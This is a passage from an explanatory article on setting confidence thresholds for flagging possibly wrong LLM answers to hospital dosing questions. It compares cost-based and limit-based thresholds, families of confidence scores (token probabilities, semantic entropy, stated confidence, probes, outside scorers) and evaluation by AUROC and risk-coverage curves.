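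| | Chance of tenfold dose | Chance of misspelling | Chance correct | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1% | 1% | 98% | 10.02 | flag |
| Answer B | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.60 | accept |

A plain confidence threshold of 0.95 would accept A and flag B, which is the wrong way round in both cases.

Most detectors give one score per answer, which doesn't show what kind of error is likely. A hospital can instead group questions by how much harm a mistake could do and give each group its own threshold. If a check costs *c* = 5, an answer about chemotherapy doses, where an error costs *L* = 1,000, would need a score of 0.995 to skip review. Answers about routine antibiotics, at *L* = 100, would need 0.95, and those at *L* = 10 would need 0.50. If an error costs less than a check, the hospital should never flag that kind of question.

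Sorting errors by severity is easier than giving each level of severity a numerical weight. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sorted bad treatment steps into the World Health Organization's five classes, which run from no harm to death. Setting a threshold requires turning such classes into numbers, and the numbers in use are rough. Wu and colleagues weighted mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24, but chose those weights because they kept the ranking of models stable. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) limits expected severity, which it measures by the distance between two drugs in a standard classification. This measure wouldn't count a tenfold dose of the right drug as an error, and according to the paper's discussion section, its link to clinical harm needs more study.

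Even rough severity weights can change what a system does. *Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) compared two versions of a medical dialogue system that chooses which questions to ask a patient. One version was trained using the probability of a wrong diagnosis, and the other using risk weighted by severity. With the weights, the paper's measure of high-severity mistakes fell from 0.069 to 0.044, and accuracy rose slightly, from 91.3% to 93.1%. Each version was trained only once, and the task was different from setting a threshold, so the result is suggestive at most.

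A hospital should also re-estimate *L* when it changes models, even if the error rate stays the same. Wang (2026) found in *ERRORQUAKE* that open-weight models of equal accuracy differ substantially in how severe their errors are. The error rate left 64.5% of the variation in a severity index unexplained.

### Costs or limits

Many teams never write down *L* and *c*. Instead, they might maximize coverage while keeping selective risk under 1%, or minimize flags while keeping error recall at or above 95%. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, note that costs are hard to state when errors and rejections are measured in different units, as injuries and pharmacists' hours are. They prove that setting a cost, a cap on selective risk or a minimum coverage leads to the same kind of rule, which accepts cases whose expected loss is below a cut-off and,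 if needed, chooses at random among those exactly at the cut-off. A recall target leads to the same rule, because flagging the answers most likely to be wrong catches a given number of errors with the fewest flags.

A 1% cap on selective risk limits the average error rate across accepted answers, so the threshold can be lower than 0.99 if very safe answers offset riskier ones. The least certain answers accepted might each have a 5% chance of being wrong. The hospital would then be accepting one error, on average, to avoid 20 checks, without having stated that tradeoff.

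The hospital's choice of setting implies how many checks it considers catching one error to be worth. With 10% of answers wrong, only the strict setting keeps selective risk under 1% without checking everything. That setting requires 195 more checks than the 0.80 threshold and catches 15 more errors, so catching an error must be worth at least 13 checks to the hospital. The hospital does not check the other 545 answers to find the last 5 errors, so catching an error must be worth at most 109 checks. The same calculation for other base error rates, again with the detector's recall and false alarm rate fixed, gives these values.

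| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Setting for selective risk under 1% | Implied price of an error | Setting for error recall of at least 95% | Implied price of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | lenient | 5 to 38 checks | strict | 66 to 589 checks |
| 100 | strict | 13 to 109 checks | strict | 13 to 109 checks |
| 300 | check everything | 29 checks or more | strict | 4 to 29 checks |

A fixed limit on a safety measure implies a different cost per error as the share of wrong answers changes, while a fixed cost per error lets the safety measure vary. A hospital that values an error at 20 checks should use the lenient setting when 2% of answers are wrong and the strict one when 10% or 30% are, but neither limit in the table leads to all three choices. The cost is the better starting point when a hospital can state it even roughly. A limit is easier to explain to a regulator or write into a contract,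 but whoever sets one should work out the cost per error it implies and consider whether they agree with it.

A limit on selective risk can also be impossible to meet, whereas setting the threshold from costs always leaves a cheapest option, even if it's to check every answer. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, looked for thresholds that would reliably keep selective risk under a limit for five open models answering questions about medical images. On one benchmark, where the models averaged 60.9% accuracy, the best existing score let the system accept only 11.5% of the pooled answers when the limit was 20% of accepted answers wrong. No threshold met a 10% limit for the pooled models, and none met a 5% limit at all.

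The two approaches combine well when staff are scarce. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that minimises weighted costs while keeping the rejection rate under a cap. Under the earlier cap of 300 reviews per 1,000 answers, the hospital's best setting at *L* = 100 is the 0.80 threshold, which costs 3,300 per 1,000 answers. The strict setting would cost 2,775, including the extra checks, so the cap adds 525 per 1,000 answers. The hospital can use this figure when discussing whether to hire another pharmacist.

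### Who should choose the cost

In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) argue that developers often shouldn't fix the cost of a rejection, because it can vary by application, user and even question, and the developer may not know it. They say the system should give an answer with a trustworthy estimate of its expected cost, and the user should accept the answer if that cost is no greater than the cost of rejecting it. They propose metrics that reward scores useful across the whole range of rejection costs. The argument depends on scores being calibrated and on users trying to minimise the total cost.

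The second requirement is doubtful on a ward. A hurried nurse might set the threshold too low without meaning any harm, because the nurse has to wait for the pharmacist but the patient suffers if the dose is wrong. The hospital could reasonably fix *L* for each kind of question and let each department set *c*, because the department knows how a delay affects its work.

### The case against a strict threshold

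In an emergency, a flag can do more harm than a wrong answer. A patient in anaphylactic shock can't wait for a pharmacist, and a roughly right dose now may be better than a perfect one in ten minutes. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gives some evidence that withholding advice can cause harm. Clinicians in the experiment treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, and a system withheld AI predictions that might mislead them. Withholding helped overall but made the clinicians more likely to leave out a needed treatment, which in this illness may be worse than giving an unneeded one. The paper concludes that abstention shouldn't be a default safety measure.

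The rejection cost *c* doesn't have to be the same for every question, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the case. If a delay costs 40 and an error costs 100, the threshold drops to 0.60, and over 1,000 such questions the lenient setting costs 8,200 against 18,700 for the strict one. The objection is correct in this case, and Chow's rule leads to the same conclusion. But wrong doses often do more harm in emergencies too, and if an error costs 800 instead of 100, the threshold goes back up to 0.95.

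A strict threshold may also push people towards worse sources. A nurse who keeps getting no answer may search the web, ask a general chatbot or rely on memory. Suppose this substitute is wrong 15% of the time, with the same harm when it is wrong, and takes 1 unit of effort. With *L* = 100, each flag then costs 15 + 1 = 16. The threshold drops to 0.84, and the lenient setting now has a lower cost than the strict one (5,680 against 7,780). The substitute may be less reliable than its average on flagged questions, since detectors tend to flag hard ones. This is a strong argument against abstaining without referral. It is a weaker argument against referral, because a competent pharmacist lowers the cost of a flag, although one who misses errors raises it.

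The hardest objection to answer fully is that nobody can state the costs. A committee can't say whether a wrong dose is worth 100 units or 130, but it only needs to know which side of a break-even point the ratio of *L* to *c* falls on. *White Elephants and Cash Cows* (Zellinger, 2026) uses a price of error in the same way to choose between language models. On hard mathematics questions, models that reason at length gave the better trade-off between accuracy and cost once a mistake cost more than $0.20. A firm that loses hundreds of dollars per mistake can choose those models without working out the exact loss. In the hospital example, a committee that thinks an error is as costly as anywhere from 13 to 109 checks should choose the strict setting.

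If the committee's estimates spread more widely than that, the two possible mistakes have unequal costs. If it picks the strict setting and errors turn out to be almost harmless, it wastes at most 350 more checks than under the lenient setting, or 1,750 units per 1,000 answers. If it picks the lenient setting and errors turn out to cost 1,000 units each, it loses 33,250 units per 1,000 answers, and the loss grows without limit as *L* rises. Uncertainty about the harm of an error is therefore a reason to lean strict when a check has a known, modest cost. If the uncertainty is about the cost of a flag, as in an emergency, the same reasoning favours the lenient setting, because any of the 350 extra flags could be the costly one.

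## How confidence scores are made

A hospital has to choose a method of producing confidence scores, and every method misses some errors, whatever the threshold. Vashurin and colleagues benchmark almost thirty methods, most of which belong to one of four families.

| Family | What it reads | Access it needs | Extra model calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | how likely the model found each word it wrote | token probabilities | none |
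| Agreement among samples | several answers to the same question | text only | usually 5 to 10 |
| Asking the model | the model's own estimate | text, or token probabilities for some versions | none or one |
| Probes | the model's internal activations | the model's weights | none |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use all four. A company that sells access to a closed model decides what to return besides the text. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude models have never returned token probabilities, Google stopped returning them with Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't return them either. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, for at most five candidates at each position, compared with twenty for GPT-4o.

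### Token probabilities

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. Suppose the answer to the nurse's question is "400 mg once daily", and its four tokens have these probabilities.

| Token | 400 | mg | once | daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
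| Natural logarithm | −0.693 | −0.051 | −0.223 | −0.105 |

Multiplying the four gives the probability of the whole answer, 0.34. The product penalises length, since an answer of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each would get only 0.36. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms over the *L* tokens and convert back:

confidence = exp[(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₗ) / *L*]

The logarithms here add up to −1.073, their average is −0.268, and the score, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities, is 0.76. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that this score stays between 0 and 1 and is easy to interpret. Its reciprocal, perplexity, is also common in papers but has no upper limit. Neither requires running the model again, because it produces the probabilities anyway.

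Averaging token probabilities can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. For example, if nineteen tokens in a twenty-token sentence have a probability of 0.99 and the number of milligrams has 0.30, the geometric mean is 0.93. A threshold of 0.80 would accept the answer even though the model put 70% of its probability on other tokens at that position. Some systems instead use the lowest token probability, which would be 0.30 here.

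Token probabilities also depend on wording. If the model splits its probability between "400 mg once daily" and "400 mg every 24 hours", each phrasing gets a lower score, though both give the same dose. A likely answer may also be wrong. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two open models the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" had a mean AUROC of 0.499, no better than chance, and the resulting scores always fell between 0.323 and 0.337. The models are now old, and the study tested how well the scores predicted disease, which is a little different from predicting whether an answer is right.

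Confidence scores can mislead when a model reasons in writing before it answers. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) used Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off from the same weights. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. One likely explanation is that a model that has already written out its conclusion is almost certain to repeat it, so the probability is weak evidence that the reasoning was sound. A hospital that set its threshold with reasoning off and later switched reasoning on could end up preferring the wrong answers.

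Token probabilities can be unreliable on hard questions even without a reasoning mode. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 700 difficult questions in mathematics, science, logic and factual recall. The average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.413 and the lowest token probability had 0.447, both worse than chance (0.5).

### Agreement among samples

A system can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in which tokens it picks, and measure how much the answers agree. This method needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any closed model, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

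Comparing the answers word for word would count "400 mg once daily" and "0.4 g every 24 hours" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. A smaller language model checks each pair, and two answers go in the same group if each one follows from the other. The system then calculates the entropy of the groups, where *p* is the share of answers in each group:

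semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose the model answers the nurse's question ten times. Seven answers mean 400 mg once daily, two mean 200 mg once daily and one means 400 mg twice daily. Their shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230 to the entropy, which totals 0.80. Entropy measures uncertainty, so Bouchard and Chauhan convert it into a confidence score by dividing it by its largest possible value, which is ln 10 = 2.30 for ten answers, and subtracting the result from one. This gives the answer to the nurse's question a confidence score of 0.65.

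| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| ten different answers | 2.30 | 0 |

In the middle of this table, an even split between two doses oddly gets a higher score than a split in which seven answers agree, because entropy also rises with the number of groups. The score also describes the whole set of answers, not the one the nurse sees, so it would still be 0.65 if the system happened to show the single answer of 400 mg twice daily. Counting how many of the other nine answers match the one on the screen would distinguish the common answer, which has six matches, from the rare one, which has none.

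Semantic entropy does reasonably well on short factual questions and badly on hard reasoning. With Llama 3.1 8B, Hayes and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.740 on trivia and 0.476 on their 700 hard questions. Drawing 20 or 40 samples instead of ten made no difference (0.486 and 0.477). With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger and more recent model that got about a quarter of the hard questions right, the AUROC on those questions was 0.489. Hayes and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the model often repeating the same wrong reasoning in every sample. The other reason they give is that the grouping step, which uses a model trained on pairs of short sentences, doesn't reliably identify whether two answers of several paragraphs mean the same thing. On mathematics problems with short numerical answers, which are easy to group, the AUROC rose to 0.582.

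### Asking the model

The simplest method with a closed model is to ask it, "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?", either in the original question or in a follow-up. A more elaborate version, usually written P(True), comes from a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. The system shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. Vashurin and colleagues note that P(True) outperformed plain sequence probability for large models but requires one more call. It also needs token probabilities, which many closed models no longer return.

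Stated confidence tends to bunch near the top of the scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100. Those answers had an average stated confidence of about 98, but only about 82% were right. In one of the two test conditions, five answers had a stated confidence below 90, and four of them were wrong. A threshold of 90 would have caught those four but accepted 22 other wrong answers. Not all strong models show this pattern. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale, and was close to calibrated in one condition and mildly overconfident in the other.

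Calibration has improved with model size and reasoning effort, but not with every release. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning and about 0.12 with more. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model of the same generation, scored 0.367, the worst in the study and worse than the previous generation. On written proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest in its comparison.

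The larger weakness of stated confidence is in ranking correct answers above wrong ones. On 1,953 answers from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, Hayes and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.610 for stated confidence. Rescaling the scores with a smooth curve cut the calibration error from 0.299 to 0.034 but left the AUROC unchanged. Having a different model grade the answers did not help on these questions, since GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 0.532 as the grader.

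### Probes

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. The last layer of Llama 3 70B, the model Gao and colleagues used, produces 8,192 of these numbers for each token. Training a probe requires a set of questions with the model's answers already marked right or wrong.

The simplest kind compares averages. Let *μ*₁ be the average activation over questions the model got right and *μ*₀ the average over questions it got wrong. The direction from one to the other is *w* = *μ*₁ − *μ*₀, and *μ* is the point halfway between them. A new question with activation *h* gets the score

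score = (*h* − *μ*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

which measures how far *h* lies from the halfway point towards the correct side. With only two numbers per activation, suppose the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The halfway point is (2, 1) and the direction is (2, 0). A question with activation (2.6, 4) then scores 0.6, and one with (1.5, 4) scores −0.5. The second number has no effect, because it didn't differ between right and wrong answers in training. These scores aren't probabilities, though a calibration set can turn them into probabilities.

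In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built probes of this kind for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each probe uses only the activation at the question's last token, before the model has written anything. They trained each probe on general trivia and tested it on trivia it hadn't seen and on five other datasets. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence, and they trained an "assessor", a classifier that is given the question's text but nothing from inside the model. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

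| Questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

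On trivia, the assessor did slightly better than the probe for most models, so the question itself contains much of the information that predicts success. The probe did better on new kinds of factual question, where the assessor's performance dropped. A probe also needs little training data. About 160 labelled questions gave robust results, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540.

The probes failed on GSM8K, whose problems take several steps of arithmetic. The same probes did well on sums like "What is 5 plus 2?", so the presence of numbers can't be the reason. Perhaps a model's activations before it starts writing reflect whether it has stored a fact, while success on a word problem depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. None of the six models used a reasoning mode, so the study didn't test how such a probe would do on a current reasoning model.

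A question-only probe can stop the model before it generates an answer, but it gives the same score whatever the model would answer. One model gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, and this was among its highest-scoring errors. The model had plausibly learned a lot about Milne and still got a digit wrong. A wrong digit in a drug dose is one of the errors the hospital most wants to catch, so the hospital would need a method that also uses the answer.

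A probe can also succeed by recognising hard questions. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on logic puzzles with one small model. A probe that read the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that difficulty couldn't help, and the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. So the activations carried some information about the particular answer, at least on these puzzles. The same test on GSM8K was inconclusive.

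### What activations add to cheaper signals

A probe that does well alone may add little to a system that already uses the other methods. To measure how much a probe adds, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, trained a combined detector on the question, the answer's text and format, token probabilities, agreement among samples and, for one task, stated confidence. They then added a probe's score and recorded the change in AUROC. One task was multiple choice. In the other, an open recall task, the models had to produce identifiers from two catalogues of security weaknesses and attack techniques, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that didn't exist.

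| Task and model | Cheaper signals | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probe scored highest on open recall, but it added almost nothing there because the simpler signals left hardly any room for improvement. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same invented identifiers could appear in both the training and the test data. The probe's gains on the two tasks are more alike when measured as a share of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC of 1. They were 14% for both models on open recall, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice. The 24% fell to 17% when Li and colleagues gave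 the simpler detector Llama's full explanation as well as the option it chose.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probes with stated confidence and with assessors, but not with token probabilities or agreement among samples. Their results therefore don't show that a probe would improve a detector that already uses those signals. A hospital that runs an open model should expect a modest gain from adding a probe and measure it on its own questions.

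### Scoring a closed model from outside

If a closed model returns only text, the hospital can't use a probe or token probabilities, and the confidence the model states ranks its answers poorly. The hospital can instead train a separate, smaller model to judge the answers. Hayes and colleagues built one called Pinocchio, which takes a question and an answer and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Each score takes one pass through an 8-billion-parameter model, and a version with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well.

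Pinocchio reached an AUROC of 0.863 on the same 1,953 answers for which stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.610. It averaged 0.814 on thirteen models whose answers it hadn't trained on, including GPT-6 Astra (0.804), which came out after the training. Its scores reflect more than question difficulty, because when some models got a question right and others got it wrong, Pinocchio ranked the right answers above the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.726.

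Some of that performance depends on conditions a hospital won't have. Pinocchio also received the names of the benchmark each question came from and the model that answered it. When both were removed, its AUROC dropped to 0.813. It was much weaker on specialist science, with an AUROC of 0.671 on chemistry questions and 0.653 on graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. It also gave scores above 0.9 to 48 wrong answers, 2.5% of the test set. An outside scorer relies only on its own training and on how the answer reads, so it may also miss a wrong number in a fluent answer. Still, an outside scorer is the most promising single method here for closed models, if the hospital can collect graded answers to its own kind of question.

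### Why some wrong answers look certain

If a model learned a maximum dose from many outdated pages and now gives the old figure a probability of 0.999, ten samples will all contain that figure about 99% of the time. When they do, the semantic entropy is zero and the wrong answer gets a confidence score of 1. Drawing more samples gives a more exact estimate of the model's probabilities but doesn't correct them. Agreement methods can therefore catch only errors that vary from one sample to the next, not systematic errors like this one.

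Suppose 40 of the hospital's 100 wrong answers are unanimous in this way, and so are 700 of its 900 correct ones. The strictest useful threshold flags every answer with any disagreement. It catches 60 errors, raises 200 false alarms and accepts 740 answers, of which 40, or 5.4%, are wrong. Any higher threshold flags everything, because the 40 errors and the 700 correct answers have the same score.

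In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well the four families detect such errors. They asked four open models trivia and science questions and sampled 15 extra answers to each question. They classed an error as repeated if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, and as varying otherwise. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two datasets.

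| Method | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free method on errors that varied across samples, but the worst on repeated errors. A repeated error gets the highest confidence score by definition, so a correct answer can at best tie with it, and the AUROC is near or below 0.5. Token probabilities fail for much the same reason. P(True) asks the model a new question, but the model answers from the same faulty knowledge. The probes' performance fell less, so the activations must contain some sign of a problem that doesn't appear in the text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli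 and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics question on which a very small model's sampled answers agreed on a wrong result while its activations were close to those typical of uncertainty.

The causes of these errors are only partly clear. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they test neither explanation. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) attributes much of the problem to post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. In the post-trained models it studied, more than 68% of the confident errors persisted through ten new samples. Among answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95, agreement among samples separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. The entropy of the model's final layer did better, at 0.686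 and 0.732, but measuring it requires access to the model's internals.

Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer as model size increased, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a greater share of larger models' errors.

Reasoning has a similar effect, making a model's wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question are the same. If a model gives five wrong answers to a question, four of them "12" and one "15", then 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, which gives 0.6. Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons of the same Qwen3 weights, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. On one set of mathematics problems it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model, and on graduate-level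 science from 0.650 to 0.771. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%.

Suppose a hospital turns reasoning on and the model's errors fall from 100 to 40 per 1,000 answers, but the detector now catches 60% of them instead of 80%. Missed errors then fall only from 20 to 16 per 1,000 answers, a 20% drop, even though total errors fall by 60%. The hospital should still turn reasoning on, but it should measure the detector's error recall again after the change.

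### What combining methods can repair

Combining scores helps when the methods miss different errors. Bouchard and Chauhan take a weighted average of several scores, using graded answers to choose the weights. The combination usually performed better than each score alone. The best single score varied greatly between datasets, so a hospital can't simply copy the weights from a paper. Althoubi found that a combination of six signals, fitted on one set of mathematics problems, did not improve results on other mathematics problems or on science questions.

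Adding a score also helps little if it measures the same thing as another score. In Kirin's experiment, the early probe did not measurably improve a detector that already used the agreement among several finished samples. A weighted average of token probability, agreement and P(True) would still give most repeated errors a high score, because all three come from the same model's probabilities.

A second model is more useful, because it may have learned different things. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had repeated one. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between models in a score that needs only their text. The score's new term is the average similarity among a model's own answers minus their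 average similarity to other models' answers. If the model's own answers are identical (similarity 1) but have an average similarity of 0.3 to other models' answers, the ordinary agreement score shows no uncertainty and the new term is 0.7.

The method took two samples from each of five models instead of ten from one, so the number of calls stayed the same. It improved both ranking and abstention across ten tasks with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap was most informative where ordinary agreement was highest, which is where the hospital needs help. The method worked best on questions with one correct answer, as most dosing questions have. When a question has several acceptable treatments, two models can disagree and both be right.

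The hospital could add a second model to its agreement detector and flag any unanimous answer that differs from the second model's. If the two models share about a tenth of their repeated errors, as in Tan and colleagues' example, this would catch 36 of the 40 remaining errors. If the second model's answer also differs from a tenth of the 700 unanimous correct answers, the check would add 70 false alarms. Selective risk would fall from 5.4% to 0.6%. The hospital would make about three extra checks for each extra error caught, which is low by the standards of the cost tables above.

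The 9.6% figure comes from trivia and science questions and one pair of models, and models may share more errors on medical questions. If both models learned the same outdated maximum dose from the same web pages, they will agree, and every score in this section may be high. Catching that error requires a source that neither model learned from, such as the current dosing handbook or a pharmacist who knows the limit has changed.

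## Testing a score where few errors can be tolerated

A hospital comparing detectors will often know only their AUROCs. Suppose detectors C and D both have an AUROC of 0.875 on the hospital's 1,000 answers, and each sorts those answers into three groups by confidence.

| Confidence | C: correct | C: wrong | D: correct | D: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 0 | 600 | 10 |
| Medium | 225 | 50 | 250 | 20 |
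| Low | 75 | 50 | 50 | 70 |

If the hospital accepts only the high-confidence answers, it gets 600 answers with no errors using C, and 610 answers with ten errors using D, a selective risk of 1.6%. The only stricter threshold on D flags every answer, so D can never meet a 1% limit. D still has the same AUROC as C because 70 of the wrong answers are in its lowest group, compared with 50 for C.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, and the hospital would never use most of them. The horizontal axis of the ROC curve is the share of wrong answers accepted. Under a 1% limit, the hospital can accept one wrong answer for every 99 correct ones, so even if it accepts all 900 correct answers, it can accept at most nine of the 100 wrong ones. Only the leftmost 9% of the curve matters, because thresholds beyond it break the limit. Chegini and colleagues cite a similar problem in privacy research, where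 attacks meant to tell whether a record was in a model's training data can have high average accuracy and still identify nobody at a realistic threshold.

AUROC can also rise without making a system more useful. Seifi and colleagues built a system that chooses its scoring method based on answer length. They then added a step that lets the model reply "unknown" and flags every answer where it does. This raised average AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79, but the share of questions the system could answer with at most 20% errors stayed at 0.48.

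### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for each threshold the hospital could choose. To draw one, the hospital sorts the answers from most to least confident and lowers the threshold one score at a time. Answers with the same score are accepted together, so the curves for C and D have three points each.

| Answers accepted | C: coverage | C: risk | D: coverage | D: risk |
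|---|---|---|---|---|
| High only | 60% | 0% | 61% | 1.6% |
| High and medium | 87.5% | 5.7% | 88% | 3.4% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

A hospital with a risk limit uses the threshold for the rightmost point on the curve that is within the limit. The coverage at that point is called "coverage at fixed risk", and it is zero if no threshold meets the limit. At a 1% limit, it is 60% for C and zero for D. At a 5% limit, it is still 60% for C but 88% for D. A hospital with a cap on reviews instead looks for the lowest risk among the points with enough coverage. If it can review 300 answers per 1,000, it needs coverage of at least 70%, and the lowest risk is 3.4%, with D.

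The better detector therefore depends on the costs. If a check costs 5 and an error costs 100, C's cheapest setting costs 2,000 per 1,000 answers and D's costs 2,950. If an error costs 10 instead, D is cheaper, at 900 compared with 1,000 for C.

Some risk-coverage curves never fall to the risk limit. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested the model gpt-6-luna on a multilingual set of questions about whether one sentence implies another. No language's curve fell to 5% risk. At 50% coverage, 8% of the accepted decisions were wrong in English and 29% were wrong in Urdu, a difference that a single curve for all languages would have hidden.

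A curve can also look smoother than it is. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) builds a confidence score from two choices by the model, whether to keep its answer and whether to bet on it. The score has only four levels, so there are at most four thresholds that accept at least one answer. A threshold also tends to look better than it is when it is chosen and tested on the same answers. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026), one model's coverage at 5% risk fell from 12% to 2% when the threshold was chosen on separate data.

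The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. Franc and colleagues describe it as the average selective risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage. C has a risk of 0% over 60% of the coverage range, 5.7% over 27.5% and 10% over 12.5%, so its AURC is 0.028. D has an AURC of 0.031. Many papers report excess AURC, which is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking.

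Perfect ranking also provides a benchmark for coverage at fixed risk. Seifi and colleagues calculated that, with risk limited to 20%, a perfect score would let their models answer 78% of short questions and 70% of those needing long answers. The best single methods reached 51% and 36%. The researchers attribute the gap to confidently wrong answers.

### Entropy scores against a correctness probe

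In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system has to meet a stated risk limit. They used four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and three sets of 1,000 questions: trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions based on research abstracts (BioASQ), and medical exam questions rewritten as open-ended questions (MedicalQA). Another language model judged whether each answer was correct.

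The study compared a correctness probe, applied to the model's activations just before it starts to answer, with entropy-based scores, including average token probability and semantic entropy over ten samples. It also combined the probe with one entropy score using a small logistic regression. On trivia, no score was best overall by AUROC.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
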